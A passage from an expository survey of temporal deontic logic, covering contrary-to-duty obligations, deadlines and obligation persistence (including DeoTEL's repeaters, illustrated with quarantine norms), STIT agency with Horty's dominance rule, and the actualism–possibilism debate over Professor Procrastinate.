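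Thomason discusses similar cases and thinks that advice isn't wrong. In one, a man who is afraid of flying has agreed to attend a meeting that he can reach only by air. He reasons that he'll probably fail to board the plane, and that if he can't attend he ought to warn the organisers, so he ought to write and cancel. Thomason calls this reasoning fallacious, because the man can attend and is treating his own future choice as if it were settled. Other people's choices are different, so a parent who learns that the babysitter is unreliable may well have to pull out of a meeting.

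Thomason admits that this sets a "heroic standard" for deliberation, and expects some readers to think the probability of backing out should count. The standard is especially demanding when someone else suffers the consequences, as Jones's neighbours do. A tree of possibilities can't settle the disagreement, because it shows what Jones can do but not how likely he is to do it.

Claßen and Delgrande instead make the obligation to tell depend on what the agent has already committed to doing later. If Jones intends to help, he ought to tell the neighbours, and if he doesn't, he ought not to. This gives him usable advice when he needs it. But intentions are easier to change than train timetables, so if Jones would rather stay at home, he can escape the duty to tell by deciding not to go, much like the reluctant flyer. His duty to go has to remain in force separately.

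### A case without time

In one case from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot's cottage rules, there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. In this case, there is a fence.

The story has no sequence of events, and both rules apply to the owner at once. On the tree, however, it is settled that there is a fence today, so it can't be obligatory that there is none today. The temporal reply is that the ban has lapsed, just as Mara's obligation to deliver by six lapsed, but this poorly describes an owner who is breaking the ban every day.

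We could read the rules as being about tomorrow. The owner could take the fence down (value 2), paint it white (1) or leave it brown (0). She ought to take it down, which is correct. But the logic gives her no duty to paint it until it is settled that the fence will stay. That may never be settled, since she could take it down on any day, so she could keep a brown fence for years without ever being obliged to paint it.

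As with the gentle murder, the analysis needs a conditional obligation of the kind Hansson introduced. Among tomorrow's histories that contain a fence, the best are those in which it is white, so O(white | fence) is true alongside O(no fence). *The Temporal Analysis of Chisholm's Paradox* (van der Torre and Tan 1998) combines temporal and preferential notions in one deontic logic, and the fence example suggests that both are necessary. Time explains how Mara's duty to deliver is replaced by a duty to ring, but not how a duty and its fallback can apply together. To explain that, the logic has to use the ranking among histories that fall short of the best.

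### Why good and bad are not enough

The ranking needs more than two grades. Suppose each history gets a 1 if everybody does as they ought and a 0 otherwise. In Mara's case, A gets a 1 and the others get a 0. This works at noon, when she ought to deliver and ought not to ring. But at ten to six, only C and D are open, and both have a value of 0. Both count as best, so ringing isn't obligatory, and neither is anything else that isn't already settled.

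Van Berkel and Lyon show that an agent can't recover once all the histories still open to her have the same value. In that situation, p is obligatory (Op) only if p is already settled (□p). As time passes, histories drop out and no new ones appear, so those that remain will always have the same value. From then on nobody can break an obligation, so no obligation can arise from a broken one.

The results are stranger with several agents. Van Berkel and Lyon consider two agents, each with two choices and an obligation they could break. Three patterns are possible. In the first, later contrary-to-duty obligations are impossible if at least one agent does what they ought. In the second, they are impossible if at least one agent fails to. In the third, they are possible only if one agent complies and the other doesn't. None of these is acceptable, since people who have just fulfilled or broken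 one obligation can still break others later and so incur contrary-to-duty obligations.

More grades help because some bad histories can then rank above others. With the values in the table, C is better than D, so Mara ought to ring. Claßen and Delgrande grade Jones's options in a similar way.

The number of grades needed depends on how many violations can occur. When someone breaks an obligation, all the best histories become unavailable, so the highest available value falls. With two grades this can happen once, and with four it can happen three times. A tenant who owes rent every month, with no end date, could miss any number of payments, so the highest value must be able to fall any number of times. Whole numbers from zero upwards eventually run out, but real numbers don't, because there is always another one between the last value and zero. Van Berkel and Lyon likewise say that real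 numbers can keep contrary-to-duty reasoning possible at all times, though they leave the choice of values to later work. Attaching values to moments instead of whole histories avoids this problem but has other difficulties.

### "Ought to" and "ought to have"

At one minute past six, Mara is breaking no present obligation in the tree, but she still ought to *have* delivered the medicine. The simplest way to express this is to look back to an earlier moment at which she ought to deliver. That moment should be the last one at which she could still have delivered on time. If we looked back to noon instead, we would unfairly say in the evening that she should have delivered, even if her neighbour had released her at four.

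Thomason distinguishes an ought for deliberating from an ought for passing judgement. In his example, he has promised to return some borrowed lecture notes by two o'clock and is at home, half an hour away. Until half past one, he ought in the deliberative sense to return them by two. After that he can't, and "he ought to be returning them" is true only in the judging sense and only condemns him. At that point he also acquires a new deliberative obligation, perhaps to ring and warn the lecturer. If he ignores that, it too becomes a ground for condemnation.

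Thomason defines the judging sense by imagining that at some point in the past things had gone more as they should. This gives a set of moments that might have been the present, and Op is true if p holds throughout the ought sets of all of them. "You oughtn't to be here", said to someone who should have left town yesterday, is true because the person is somewhere else in those alternative presents. The deliberative sense is the special case in which the set of moments contains only the actual present. Thomason leaves open how to choose the alternatives, although the choice determines how much better the past is supposed to have gone.

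Marra argues that the choice between "should" and "should have" depends on which possibilities the speakers treat as open, not on which ones really are, so looking back in time isn't enough to explain it. In Marra's example, a mother reminds her son that he must take his little brother to a funfair tomorrow. He agrees to go, "even though I should have written my report tomorrow". He could still stay at home tomorrow and write the report, but "should have" is the natural form because he and his mother now take it for granted that he is going. If he had refused to go, he would have said "I should write my report tomorrow".

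In Marra's temporal update semantics, sentences change an information state, which contains the current time, the histories that the speakers treat as possible, and a record of which histories are at least as good as which others.

- "You ought to send it" is acceptable only if the speakers treat both sending and not sending as possible. If so, any history in which you send it becomes better than any in which you don't.
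- "You ought to have sent it" takes the speakers back to a time when both were still possible and makes the same change to the ranking as of that time. What they now believe to have happened stays the same.

A speaker can also use the past tense without knowing what happened. A teacher who hasn't checked the pigeonhole can say on Saturday that Sara had to hand in her homework on Friday. This works like "ought to", except that the event is in the past.

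Because these sentences change the ranking, a speaker who says "you ought to have sent everybody a reminder" can set a standard that nobody had thought of at the time. Looking back along the tree could only identify an obligation that already existed. This leaves open whether a new standard can fairly be applied to a past act, but people talk this way, and they often accept the criticism.

The account also suggests why Chisholm's sentences sound odd together. Once everyone accepts that Smith has robbed Jones, one can no longer say that he ought to refrain, only that he ought to have refrained and that, if he had, he ought not to have been punished. The present-tense sentences are acceptable only if they come before the news of the robbery. However, Marra's method of combining sentences about the same period ignores their order, a problem she leaves to later work.

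The definitions have a more basic flaw. Marra counts a state as absurd if it contains two histories neither of which is at least as good as the other. Suppose you learn that you ought to ring your parents and ought to send the reminder, both in the same period. Under the duty to ring, a history in which you only send the reminder is not as good as one in which you only ring. Under the duty to send, the reverse holds. The two histories can't be compared, so two compatible duties produce an absurd state. Marra could allow histories that can't be compared, but her ban on them also excludes real conflicts, such as a duty to ring and a duty not to. Without the ban, the system would need another way to distinguish conflicting duties from compatible ones.

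## Deadlines, persistence and cancellation

On the tree, Mara's obligation to deliver by six disappears as soon as she can no longer meet it. This is right for some obligations, but a driver who misses the deadline for paying a fine still owes the money. A logic of changing obligations has to specify what happens to an obligation when its deadline passes, and what keeps it in force until then.

### Three kinds of temporal obligation

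Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, sort obligations by when a person must comply. A punctual obligation requires compliance at the moment it arises. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, give the example of a hotel employee who must make sure the entrance is unlocked whenever a client is standing at it. A maintenance obligation requires something to stay true until a deadline, as when Mara must keep the medicine cool until she hands it over. An achievement obligation, such as her promise to deliver by six, requires something to be true at least once by a deadline.

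| | Punctual | Maintenance | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | when the norm's condition holds | when the norm's condition holds | when the norm's condition holds |
| Met | if p holds at that moment | if p holds at every moment up to the deadline | as soon as p holds, up to the deadline |
| Broken | if p fails at that moment | at each moment when p fails | at the deadline, if p has never held |
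| After a breach | ends, unless the condition holds again | normally continues to the deadline | ends or continues, depending on the case |

The last row is partly a matter of choice. Someone who slips out of quarantine for an hour should presumably go back, so a maintenance obligation ought to survive a breach, although Soldà and colleagues mention an earlier system in which it doesn't. Some achievement obligations survive a breach and others don't. *Meeting the Deadline*, by Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, contrasts a conference paper, which there is no point in submitting late, with a traffic fine, which the driver still has to pay. Both obligations have the form "do p before d", so their form doesn't show which one survives the deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk have the modeller list the norms whose obligations end at the deadline. The list includes the norm about delivering a wedding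 cake but not the one about paying for it.

The problem is worse for an achievement obligation with no deadline, because no finite record of events can show that anyone has broken it. Suppose a seller must give a receipt to anyone who pays, but the rule doesn't say when. As Hindriks and van Riemsdijk point out, she can always say that she will do it later. In temporal logic the requirement is F(receipt), and any finite record without a receipt can be extended by a state in which she hands one over, which makes the formula true. Maintenance obligations with no end have the opposite problem. A single lapse breaks G(door locked), but no finite record can show that anyone has met it.

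Rules like the seller's are easy to write by accident. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for tracking obligations about data use, with a hospital as the running example. One rule requires a doctor to share a treatment plan with the patient after the patient's lab results are ready. The rule gives a starting point but no deadline, so as it stands, a doctor can put off sharing the plan indefinitely without breaching it.

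### A logic of deadlines

Jan Broersen, Frank Dignum, Virginia Dignum and John-Jules Meyer defined obligations with deadlines in two papers, *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (2004) and *Meeting the Deadline*. The definitions below come from *Meeting the Deadline* and use a branching tree and a violation marker V, much like the marker in Meyer's earlier logic of actions.

Write O(p ≤ d) for "Mara ought to bring about p before d". The simple definition makes this true if, on every path from the present, any state where d holds and she hasn't yet brought about p is marked V. Equivalently:

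O(p ≤ d) = ¬E(¬p U (d ∧ ¬V))

Here E means "on at least one path", and p is short for "Mara brings about p". The formula rules out any path that reaches the deadline with p still undone and no violation.

Unfortunately, this creates far too many obligations. If Mara has breakfast before noon on every path, then no path reaches noon without breakfast, and so she is obliged to have breakfast before noon. Dignum and colleagues suspect that the cause is a missing link between failure and violation. The definition says that failing leads to a violation, but not that a violation occurs only if she fails. They therefore offer a stricter definition, with four conditions:

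- The deadline arrives on every path.
- No state before the deadline is marked V.
- If Mara brings about p before the deadline, no state from then on is marked V.
- If she doesn't, every state from the deadline onwards is marked V.

This removes only some of the unwanted obligations. If Mara has breakfast before noon on every path and never commits a violation, all four conditions hold, so she is still obliged to have breakfast. Thomason's definition had the same problem, because it made anything settled obligatory. Adding the requirement that she could fail to have breakfast would fix it here too.

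The stricter definition also works badly when someone has more than one obligation. Suppose Mara must deliver the medicine by six and pay her rent by Friday. On a path where she delivers the medicine but misses the rent, the first obligation implies that she is never in violation afterwards, and the second implies that she is in violation from Friday on. So the two obligations can't both hold while such a path is possible, which it usually is.

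The obvious remedy is to give every obligation its own marker. Dignum and colleagues consider this for a slightly different reason, namely that this month's rent and next month's are different obligations. They also see that unrelated markers can obscure conflicts. If someone is obliged to pay a conference fee and later forbidden to pay for any conference, the two norms conflict, but the conflict no longer shows when their markers are unrelated. They suggest including each obligation's details (who, what and by when) in its marker so that the logic can relate one violation to another, but they leave the rules for doing so to later work.

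It also matters who brings about p. In their example, a researcher is supposed to write a paper's introduction but doesn't, and a co-author tired of waiting writes it instead. Whether the researcher has complied depends on whether the obligation was for there to be an introduction or for that person to write it. Dignum and colleagues choose the second reading, so they need an operator for what a particular agent achieves. Broersen later analyzed deadlines in a logic of what agents can bring about, in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL, with an Application*.

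### How an unmet obligation reaches the next moment

If Mara ought to deliver at some point today and hasn't yet, it seems obvious that she still ought to. Simply combining standard deontic logic with linear temporal logic doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose there are two ideal histories, one in which Mara delivers at noon and one in which she delivers at three. At noon OF(deliver) is true, because both histories contain a delivery at noon or later. Mara actually does nothing at noon. At one minute past, the same two histories are still the ideal ones, but the first contains no further delivery, so OF(deliver) is now false. Her obligation has lapsed because she met it in an ideal history, even though she has not actually delivered.

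Broersen and Brunel (2007), in *Preservation of obligations in a temporal and deontic framework*, fix this by considering only ideal histories that share the actual past. At one minute past noon, that excludes the history with the noon delivery, since Mara didn't deliver then. The other history remains, and it still contains a delivery. They characterise the states in which unmet obligations carry over as those in which the person isn't violating any obligation about the present moment. Suppose Mara also ought to be keeping the medicine cool at noon, and she has left it in the sun. No ideal history shares that past, so the logic switches to a lower level of ideality. Whether she must still deliver depends on what the histories at that level contain. Broersen and Brunel's 2008 paper, *What I Fail to Do Today, I Have to Do Tomorrow*, calls this carrying over of unmet obligations the propagation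 property. *Decision Procedures for a Deontic Logic Modeling Temporal Inheritance of Obligations* takes up the same question because it arises in checking security policies.

When histories have fixed values, as in the table of Mara's evening, the tree already behaves this way. An unmet obligation to do something eventually carries over while any of the best histories remain open. In both approaches, then, the obligation is recomputed at each moment from the ideal histories that remain, rather than stored. This is elegant, but it makes cancellation awkward, because there is no single item to delete when a neighbour rings to say not to bother.

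### Event deadlines and clock deadlines

Some deadlines are set by a clock and others by an event. Akaichi and colleagues give a hospital example of a clock deadline, in which the doctor must sign the diagnostic report within twelve hours of the patient's discharge. In Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's example of an event deadline, the seller must hand over the receipt before the buyer leaves the shop.

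If the buyer never leaves, the seller again has no deadline. Dignum and colleagues list three possible views of an obligation whose deadline never comes: such an obligation is impossible, it is empty and nobody can break it, or the person must still comply at some point. Their simple definition matches the second view and their stricter one the first. The third is probably closest to what people mean, but it implies that a person who puts the duty off forever is in breach, though the breach occurs at no particular moment.

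A clock deadline always comes, provided that time keeps moving. A formal model must include this condition, since an endless sequence of states could otherwise all fall within the last minute before the deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk therefore require that the times in a sequence eventually pass any given point. Their model attaches a real-number time to each state in a sequence of separate states. This is a useful compromise because obligations and deadlines combine fairly easily when time moves in steps but run into several problems when it is continuous, as Dignum and Kuiper (1998) found in *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*. One evident difficulty is that continuous time has no next moment for an unmet obligation to pass to. With this compromise, however, a deadline can fall between two states, in which case the violation appears only in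 the later one.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk write a norm as a triple of a condition, a goal and the time allowed. The triple (paid, receipt, 1 day) means that whenever a buyer has paid, the seller must provide a receipt within a day. Such a deadline depends on when the condition holds, so it can be unclear which deadline applies if the condition holds at more than one time. Suppose people must leave a building within ten minutes if the alarm rings. If the alarm is still ringing two minutes later, the condition still holds, but nobody should get two extra minutes. But if someone announces that everyone has ten minutes to leave, and repeats the announcement two minutes later, the deadline arguably does move.

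The modeller has to say which case applies. In the alarm case, the norm blocks itself, so it can't create a new obligation while an earlier one is in force. In the loudspeaker case, the norm cancels its earlier obligation and replaces it with a new one. Blocking stops when the earlier obligation ends, so if the modeller has also listed the alarm norm among those whose obligations end at the deadline, anybody still inside after ten minutes of ringing gets another ten minutes to leave.

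Cancelling has its own loophole, since a teacher who keeps announcing "back in class within ten minutes" can postpone the deadline forever. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk rule out infinite chains of postponements. But even a thousand postponements make a finite chain, so nobody can observe a teacher breaking this restriction in finite time. This restriction has the same weakness as the receipt rule with no deadline, and a limit on the number of extensions would work better.

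Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider (2021), in *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic*, put time intervals directly on the deontic operators. In their example, a customer should collect a parcel at the door when it arrives, three to five days after ordering. A customer who misses it gets a notice and then has seven days to collect the parcel from the post office. If the notice comes on day 5 and the customer turns up on day 18, the breach dates from day 12. A customer who gets there by day 12 satisfies the combined norm, even though collecting at the door was the preferred outcome. (They suggest a label to record that it was satisfied only in the second-best way.)

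This is more lenient than the definition in *Meeting the Deadline*, in which violations are permanent. Dignum and colleagues concede that permanent violations fit poorly with ordinary practice, where people can redeem a violation by accepting the sanction. The lenient treatment seems right for a parcel, but for a speeding fine one would usually want to record that the driver sped as well as that the driver paid.

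### DeoTEL and its repeaters

DeoTEL, a system presented by Soldà and colleagues, keeps obligations in force with what they call a repeater. It builds on equilibrium logic, the theory behind answer set programming, a family of languages in which programs are written as rules and a solver searches for the sets of conclusions that the rules support. Solvers exist for the temporal version, but Soldà and colleagues had not yet implemented DeoTEL itself, and reasoning in the full logic takes a lot of computation.

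Soldà and colleagues reject the more obvious way to express an achievement obligation, which is to put a temporal formula after the O, as in OF(deliver). Their reason is inheritance, the principle that caused trouble in the gentle murder case. Suppose you ought to pay by January. Anyone who pays by January has also paid by February and by every later date, so inheritance gives you infinitely many obligations. You meet them all if you pay in December and break them all if you never pay, although the contract mentions only one. This makes it impossible to count how many obligations someone has met or broken.

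The objection is more about how to count obligations than about which statements of obligation are true. "You ought to pay by February" sounds odd said to someone who must pay by January, but it isn't clearly false. One could keep inheritance and count only the obligations that came directly from a norm, as Hindriks and van Riemsdijk do by recording which norm produced each one. Still, anyone who wants to attach fines to breaches needs some list of the obligations that count, and DeoTEL builds one into the logic.

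Another reason to avoid OF(deliver) is specific to DeoTEL, whose O operator distributes over "or". An obligation to do one thing or another therefore amounts to an obligation to do the one or an obligation to do the other. This blocks Ross's paradox, in which the duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, which one could apparently meet by burning it. But "eventually" is in effect a long "or" (now, or at the next moment, or at the one after that), so OF(deliver) and FO(deliver) are equivalent in DeoTEL.

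For the same reason, OXp is equivalent to XOp. It is obligatory today that p be true tomorrow if and only if it will be obligatory tomorrow that p be true then, so no one can cancel the obligation overnight. Soldà and colleagues note that an earlier system gave up one direction of this equivalence to allow cancellation. They keep the equivalence and remove timing from the O operator altogether.

A repeater is a new atomic sentence, Rep(α, S), where α is a formula and S is a set of stopping conditions. Two axioms govern it.

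- Derivation: whenever Rep(α, S) is true, α is true.
- Propagation: if Rep(α, S) is true now, no condition in S is true now, and nothing establishes that the repeater is false at the next state, then Rep(α, S) is true at the next state.

The second axiom is defeasible. DeoTEL distinguishes ¬p, which means only that p has no support, from ∼p, which means that p is false. A repeater continues by default, but a rule that yields ∼Rep(α, S) cancels it. The logic doesn't determine who is entitled to cancel a repeater.

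With p for what the person must do and d for the deadline, the two longer-lasting kinds of obligation are:

- Maintain(p, d) = Rep(Op, {d})
- Achieve(p, d) = Rep((d ∨ p) → Op, {d, p})

Maintain produces a new punctual obligation at every state up to and including the one where d occurs, even after a breach. Achieve produces exactly one, at the first state where p or d is true. If the person does p in time, Op appears at that state, already met, and the repeater stops. If d comes first, Op appears then, and the person either does p at the last moment or breaks the obligation.

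This works well for an auditor but is less helpful to the person with the duty. On the morning of Mara's promise, DeoTEL yields only the conclusion that a repeater is running. The obligation, "Mara ought to deliver", doesn't appear until she delivers or time runs out. A planning agent would therefore have to consult the repeaters as well as the obligations.

### A week in quarantine

Soldà and colleagues illustrate the system with norms from a pandemic:

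- **A.** If you test positive, you must stay in quarantine until you test negative: positive → Maintain(quarantine, negative).
- **B.** If you test positive and are in quarantine, you must report your quarantine before you test negative: (positive ∧ quarantine) → Achieve(report, negative).
- **C.** While you are violating the obligation to quarantine, you must not report that you are in quarantine.
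- **D.** If you violate the obligation to quarantine, you must pay a fine by the end of the month: violation → Achieve(fine, month-end).
- **E.** When the lockdown ends, the obligations to quarantine and to report are cancelled: lockdown-ends → ∼Maintain(quarantine, negative), and likewise for reporting.

Each norm begins with G, so it applies at every state. Suppose each day is one state, Leo tests positive on a Monday, and the month ends that Friday.

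| Day | What happens | Due that day | Still running the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Leo tests positive and stays in | quarantine (met) | quarantine, report |
| Tuesday | he goes out | quarantine (broken); not reporting (met) | quarantine, report, fine |
| Wednesday | he stays in | quarantine (met) | fine |
| Thursday | the lockdown ends | nothing | fine |
| Friday | the month ends and he pays | fine (met) | nothing |

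On Monday the positive test starts two repeaters. The repeater from A immediately yields an obligation to be in quarantine, and Leo meets this obligation. The repeater from B yields nothing yet, since Leo has neither reported nor tested negative.

On Tuesday the quarantine repeater has carried over, so going out is a violation. That violation triggers C, a punctual prohibition that lasts only while he is out, and D, which starts a repeater for the fine. If he had tested negative that day, the report would also have been due, and he would have been both obliged and forbidden to report. DeoTEL can tolerate that conflict as long as the facts determine whether he reported.

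On Wednesday Leo is again obliged to be in quarantine, despite Tuesday's breach. None of the stopping conditions has occurred, so by default both of Monday's repeaters would continue. But the lockdown ends on Thursday, and E makes both repeaters false at that state, so the propagation axiom doesn't apply. Leo may go out on Thursday, and he never has to report. He has neither met nor broken the reporting obligation.

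The cancellation doesn't affect the fine, because E covers only quarantine and reporting, and Tuesday's violation remains in the trace. A government that also wanted to pardon people would need another rule.

E cancels obligations but does not change norm A. If the end of the lockdown is an event that happens only on Thursday, then a positive test the following week puts Leo back in quarantine, which the government presumably did not intend. If he tests positive on Thursday itself, A makes the quarantine repeater true and E makes it false, so the rules have no model. A modeller can avoid both results by adding "and the lockdown is still on" to the conditions of A and B, but E is still necessary to stop the repeaters already running.

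If Leo goes out on both Tuesday and Wednesday, D is triggered twice, but he owes only one fine because D makes the same atomic sentence true both times. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's model seems to handle repeated fines better. In their example, someone gets a second 50-euro fine before paying the first, and the model records two obligations with different deadlines. But one of its constraints ends every obligation to achieve a goal once the goal is true, whatever the deadline, so a single payment of 50 euros would clear both. In either system, the modeller has to name the fines separately to keep them distinct.

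The other oddity arises if Leo doesn't pay. The month-end is a stopping condition, so on Saturday in DeoTEL he has broken the obligation and no longer has to pay, just as an obligation to submit a conference paper ends at the deadline. This can be solved by adding the norm that if he violates the obligation to pay, then Maintain(fine, fine). The norm renews the obligation each day until he pays, but it also counts each day of delay as a new violation.

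### Permissions that one use exhausts

The same device works for permissions, written P. A maintenance permission, Rep(Pp, {d}), allows p any number of times up to the deadline. Soldà and colleagues use one to let people leave quarantine in an emergency until the emergency is over. An achievement permission, Rep(Pp, {d, p}), also has p as a stopping condition, so it can be used only once. In their example, a customer may return a product on any day before the deadline, and the permission ends once she has done so.

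Kharraz and colleagues also model a right to return goods within thirty days of collecting them, and using this right doesn't exhaust it. Their logic evaluates separately whether people have done their duty and whether they have used their rights. A customer who collects the goods on day 3 has used the right if she returns them on day 31, but not if she returns them on day 37. The late return doesn't break any duty, because a permission to do something during one period doesn't forbid it at other times. To forbid late returns, the seller needs what Kharraz and colleagues call a strict permission, which adds a prohibition covering all times outside the interval.

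DeoTEL's exhausted permissions leave a similar gap. Pp means that p is positively not forbidden, and that information is lost when the repeater stops, but losing a permission doesn't create a prohibition. If a visitor walks in again on a used single-entry ticket, no rule permits or forbids her second entry. A separate prohibition has to be written to forbid it.

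## Actions and choices that unfold over time

The formula O(deliver) doesn't mention Mara, so it could mean that the medicine ought to arrive, however it gets there, or that she ought to bring it. Logicians call the first reading an ought-to-be and the second an ought-to-do, and one English sentence can express either. The online course notes *Session 10* give the example "Albert ought to win the medal". The speaker may mean that Albert deserves it after training so hard, which puts no duty on him, or that he had better train hard because his team needs the medal.

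Deontic logicians have two established ways to include agents in their logics, as van Berkel (2023) explains in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*. One is to name actions and attach obligations to them. The other is to leave actions unnamed and describe what an agent's choices bring about.

### Obligations attached to actions

Meyer's logic names actions and marks states of violation with V. An action α is forbidden if [α]V and obligatory if [−α]V. It is permitted if ¬[α]V, meaning that at least one way of doing α ends without a violation. These definitions reduce obligation to facts about where actions lead and which states are violations.

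The rule "after borrowing a book, you ought to return it" becomes [borrow]O(return). This expands to [borrow][−return]V, which means that after any borrowing, doing anything other than returning the book ends in a violation. The rule doesn't oblige anyone to borrow. The formula O(borrow; return), where the semicolon means "and then", is stronger. It amounts to O(borrow) ∧ [borrow]O(return), because someone can fail to carry out the sequence either by not borrowing or by borrowing and then not returning.

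This avoids a problem with Mara's promise, where "Mara promised" stayed true forever and kept implying a duty to deliver. Here the duty holds in the state that borrowing leads to. Returning the book leads to another state, where the formula implies no duty. But the formula makes the return due at once, since any other next action counts as not returning the book. A rule for two-week loans would also need a deadline.

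Sequences cause a worse problem, because only the final state counts. Suppose stealing a car always leads to a state marked V, but the thief can then park it legally, which leads to an unmarked state. Stealing is forbidden, yet "steal and then park" is permitted. Making V permanent would forbid the sequence, but every state after the theft would then be marked. Both [α]V and [−α]V would hold for every action α, so everything the thief might do next would be both forbidden and obligatory. Van der Meyden's logic avoids both problems by also covering the states along the way.

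Krister Segerberg later proposed a dynamic deontic logic modelled on the logic of changing beliefs. He wanted it to express whether an action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and also whether an agent is about to do it or has just done it. A norm about borrowers could then use "has just done" to refer directly to the borrowing.

### Seeing to it that

The best-known logic of choice is STIT, short for "seeing to it that", which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in 1988. It adds each agent's choices to the branching tree. At every moment, an agent's options divide the open histories into groups, with each history in exactly one group. The agent chooses a group, and everything else that happens determines which history in that group comes about.

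[Mara]p, "Mara sees to it that p", is true if p holds on every history in the group she chooses. At twenty to six, she can set off or stay at home. If nothing can go wrong on the way, every history in which she sets off includes a delivery by six, so by setting off she sees to it that she delivers on time. If she could get a puncture, neither option would guarantee an on-time delivery, and by setting off she would see to it only that she sets off. Under this definition, she also sees to it that p whenever p is already settled as true, so some versions also require that p could still have failed.

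STIT also assumes that agents are independent, meaning that each agent can take any option they have at a given moment, whatever the others choose at that moment. If Mara can knock or walk away, and her neighbour can call out or keep quiet, all four combinations are possible. Mara's choice can remove options he would have had later, but not any that he has now.

*Agency and deontic logic* (Horty, 2001) shows that an ought-to-do is not in general an ought-to-be about what the agent does. So "Mara ought to deliver" can't in general be expressed as O[Mara]deliver, "it ought to be that Mara sees to it that she delivers". This form does separate the two readings about Albert. If winning isn't within his power, O(win) can be true while O[Albert]win is false, and he ought to see to it that he performs as well as he can.

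His counterexample is gambling. In the *Session 10* version, refraining has a value of 5, losing has a value of −20, and winning is the best outcome. The agent gambles and wins in the best history, so it ought to be that she sees to it that she gambles. She therefore has a duty to gamble, however likely she is to lose.

### Horty's dominance rule

Horty replaces this with a more cautious rule:

1. Sort the open histories into cases according to what the other agents choose.
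2. Within each case, compare the agent's options. One option is at least as good as another if its worst outcome is no worse than the other's best outcome.
3. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and the reverse isn't true.
4. Discard all the dominated options. The agent ought to see to it that p if every remaining option guarantees p.

Suppose Mara decides whether to cycle or take the bus while a road crew decides whether to close the bridge. Each combination of their choices has one outcome.

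| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mara cycles | 9 (on time) | 5 (on time, after a steep detour) |
| Mara takes the bus | 7 (on time) | 1 (late) |

Cycling is better than taking the bus whether the bridge is open or closed, so it dominates and Mara ought to cycle. Cycling also gets her there on time in both cases, so she ought to see to it that she is on time. Without the division into cases, neither option would dominate, because the worst outcome of cycling (5) is worse than the best outcome of taking the bus (7).

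If the 7 is changed to a 10, the bus is better when the bridge is open and the bicycle is better when it is closed, so neither option dominates. Mara then has no duty to cycle, and because the bus might be late, she no longer has a duty to be on time. This is true even if the crew almost always closes the bridge. The gambler likewise has no duty to gamble and no duty to refrain, even when she is nearly certain to lose. The rule avoids a bad command in these cases by imposing no duty either way. *Session 10* mentions probabilistic versions of STIT as a response to examples like this.

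A good reason to count only other agents' choices as cases is that an agent's own action can affect how likely other events are. For example, suppose slacking has a value of 6 for a student if she passes an exam and 2 if she fails, while studying has a value of 4 if she passes and 0 if she fails. If passing and failing were the cases, slacking would dominate. But if studying raises her chance of passing from 10% to 80%, its average value is 3.2, while that of slacking is 2.4. Horty's rule blocks the argument for slacking, since passing isn't another agent's choice. The rule doesn't require her to study, though, because each option could turn out worse than the other, so neither dominates.

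Horty applies the same rule to groups, and a group's duties can differ from those of its members. In another example from the notes, Rick and Morty are planning a party, and it would be best if one invited A and the other invited B. Each ought to invite A or B, and together they ought to invite both. If they both invite A, each has done his own duty, but as a group they have not done theirs.

A review of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that the book's main limitation is perhaps its emphasis on utilitarianism. The rule itself requires only a ranking of histories, which could equally reflect how fully people keep their promises.

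### Professor Procrastinate

So far, Mara has made one choice at a time. Many duties take several choices to fulfil, which raises the question of whether someone should accept a task that she could do but wouldn't. Holly Smith published a case of this kind in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it famous in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a version in which a student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. Procrastinate can write the review, but if she accepts, she will freely put it off until it's too late. Only the order of the values in the table matters to the argument.

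| What Procrastinate does | What happens to the student | Value |
|---|---|---|
| accepts and writes the review | gets a first-rate job offer | 10 |
| declines | gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer | 5 |
| accepts and doesn't write it | gets no offer | 0 |

Actualists think that she ought to decline:

1. If she accepts, she won't write the review, and the student will get no offer.
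2. If she declines, the student will get a second-rate offer.
3. Of the acts open to her now, she ought to do the one that would actually turn out best.
4. So she ought to decline.

Possibilists think that she ought to accept:

1. The best course she can take is to accept and write the review.
2. She ought to take the best course she can.
3. If she ought to do two things, she ought to do each of them.
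4. So she ought to accept.

The main objection to possibilism is that following its advice can lead to the worst outcome. If Procrastinate accepts because she ought to, the student ends up with nothing. The possibilist's conclusion stays the same however terrible that outcome is. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write the review. They admit that a friend who knows her well should advise her to decline, but deny that the advice would be true. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares such advice to telling a contrary child to turn left because he needs to turn right.

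The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help the student merely because she is disposed to behave badly. In a more extreme case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer can refrain from killing anyone, but if he spares one person today, he will kill ten tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill today. Actualists can answer that ignoring what people would do also leads to bad outcomes, such as the student being left without a job offer.

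Possibilism can also be too lenient. Apathetic Andy could play video games tonight and give to charity tomorrow, but he will in fact give only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Possibilism permits him to play games because playing games and then giving is one of the best courses he can take.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they agree that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, because this is the best of her courses over the whole period. They reject the third premise of the possibilist argument, so they can add that she ought to decline, which is the better of her two immediate options. She can't do both, but she can avoid breaking any obligation, because if she did accept and write the review, accepting would no longer turn out badly and she would have no duty to decline. Their view conflicts with standard deontic logic and with Horty's,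 in which a duty to do two things implies a duty to do each. A logic for their view would have to record which set of options each "ought" refers to.

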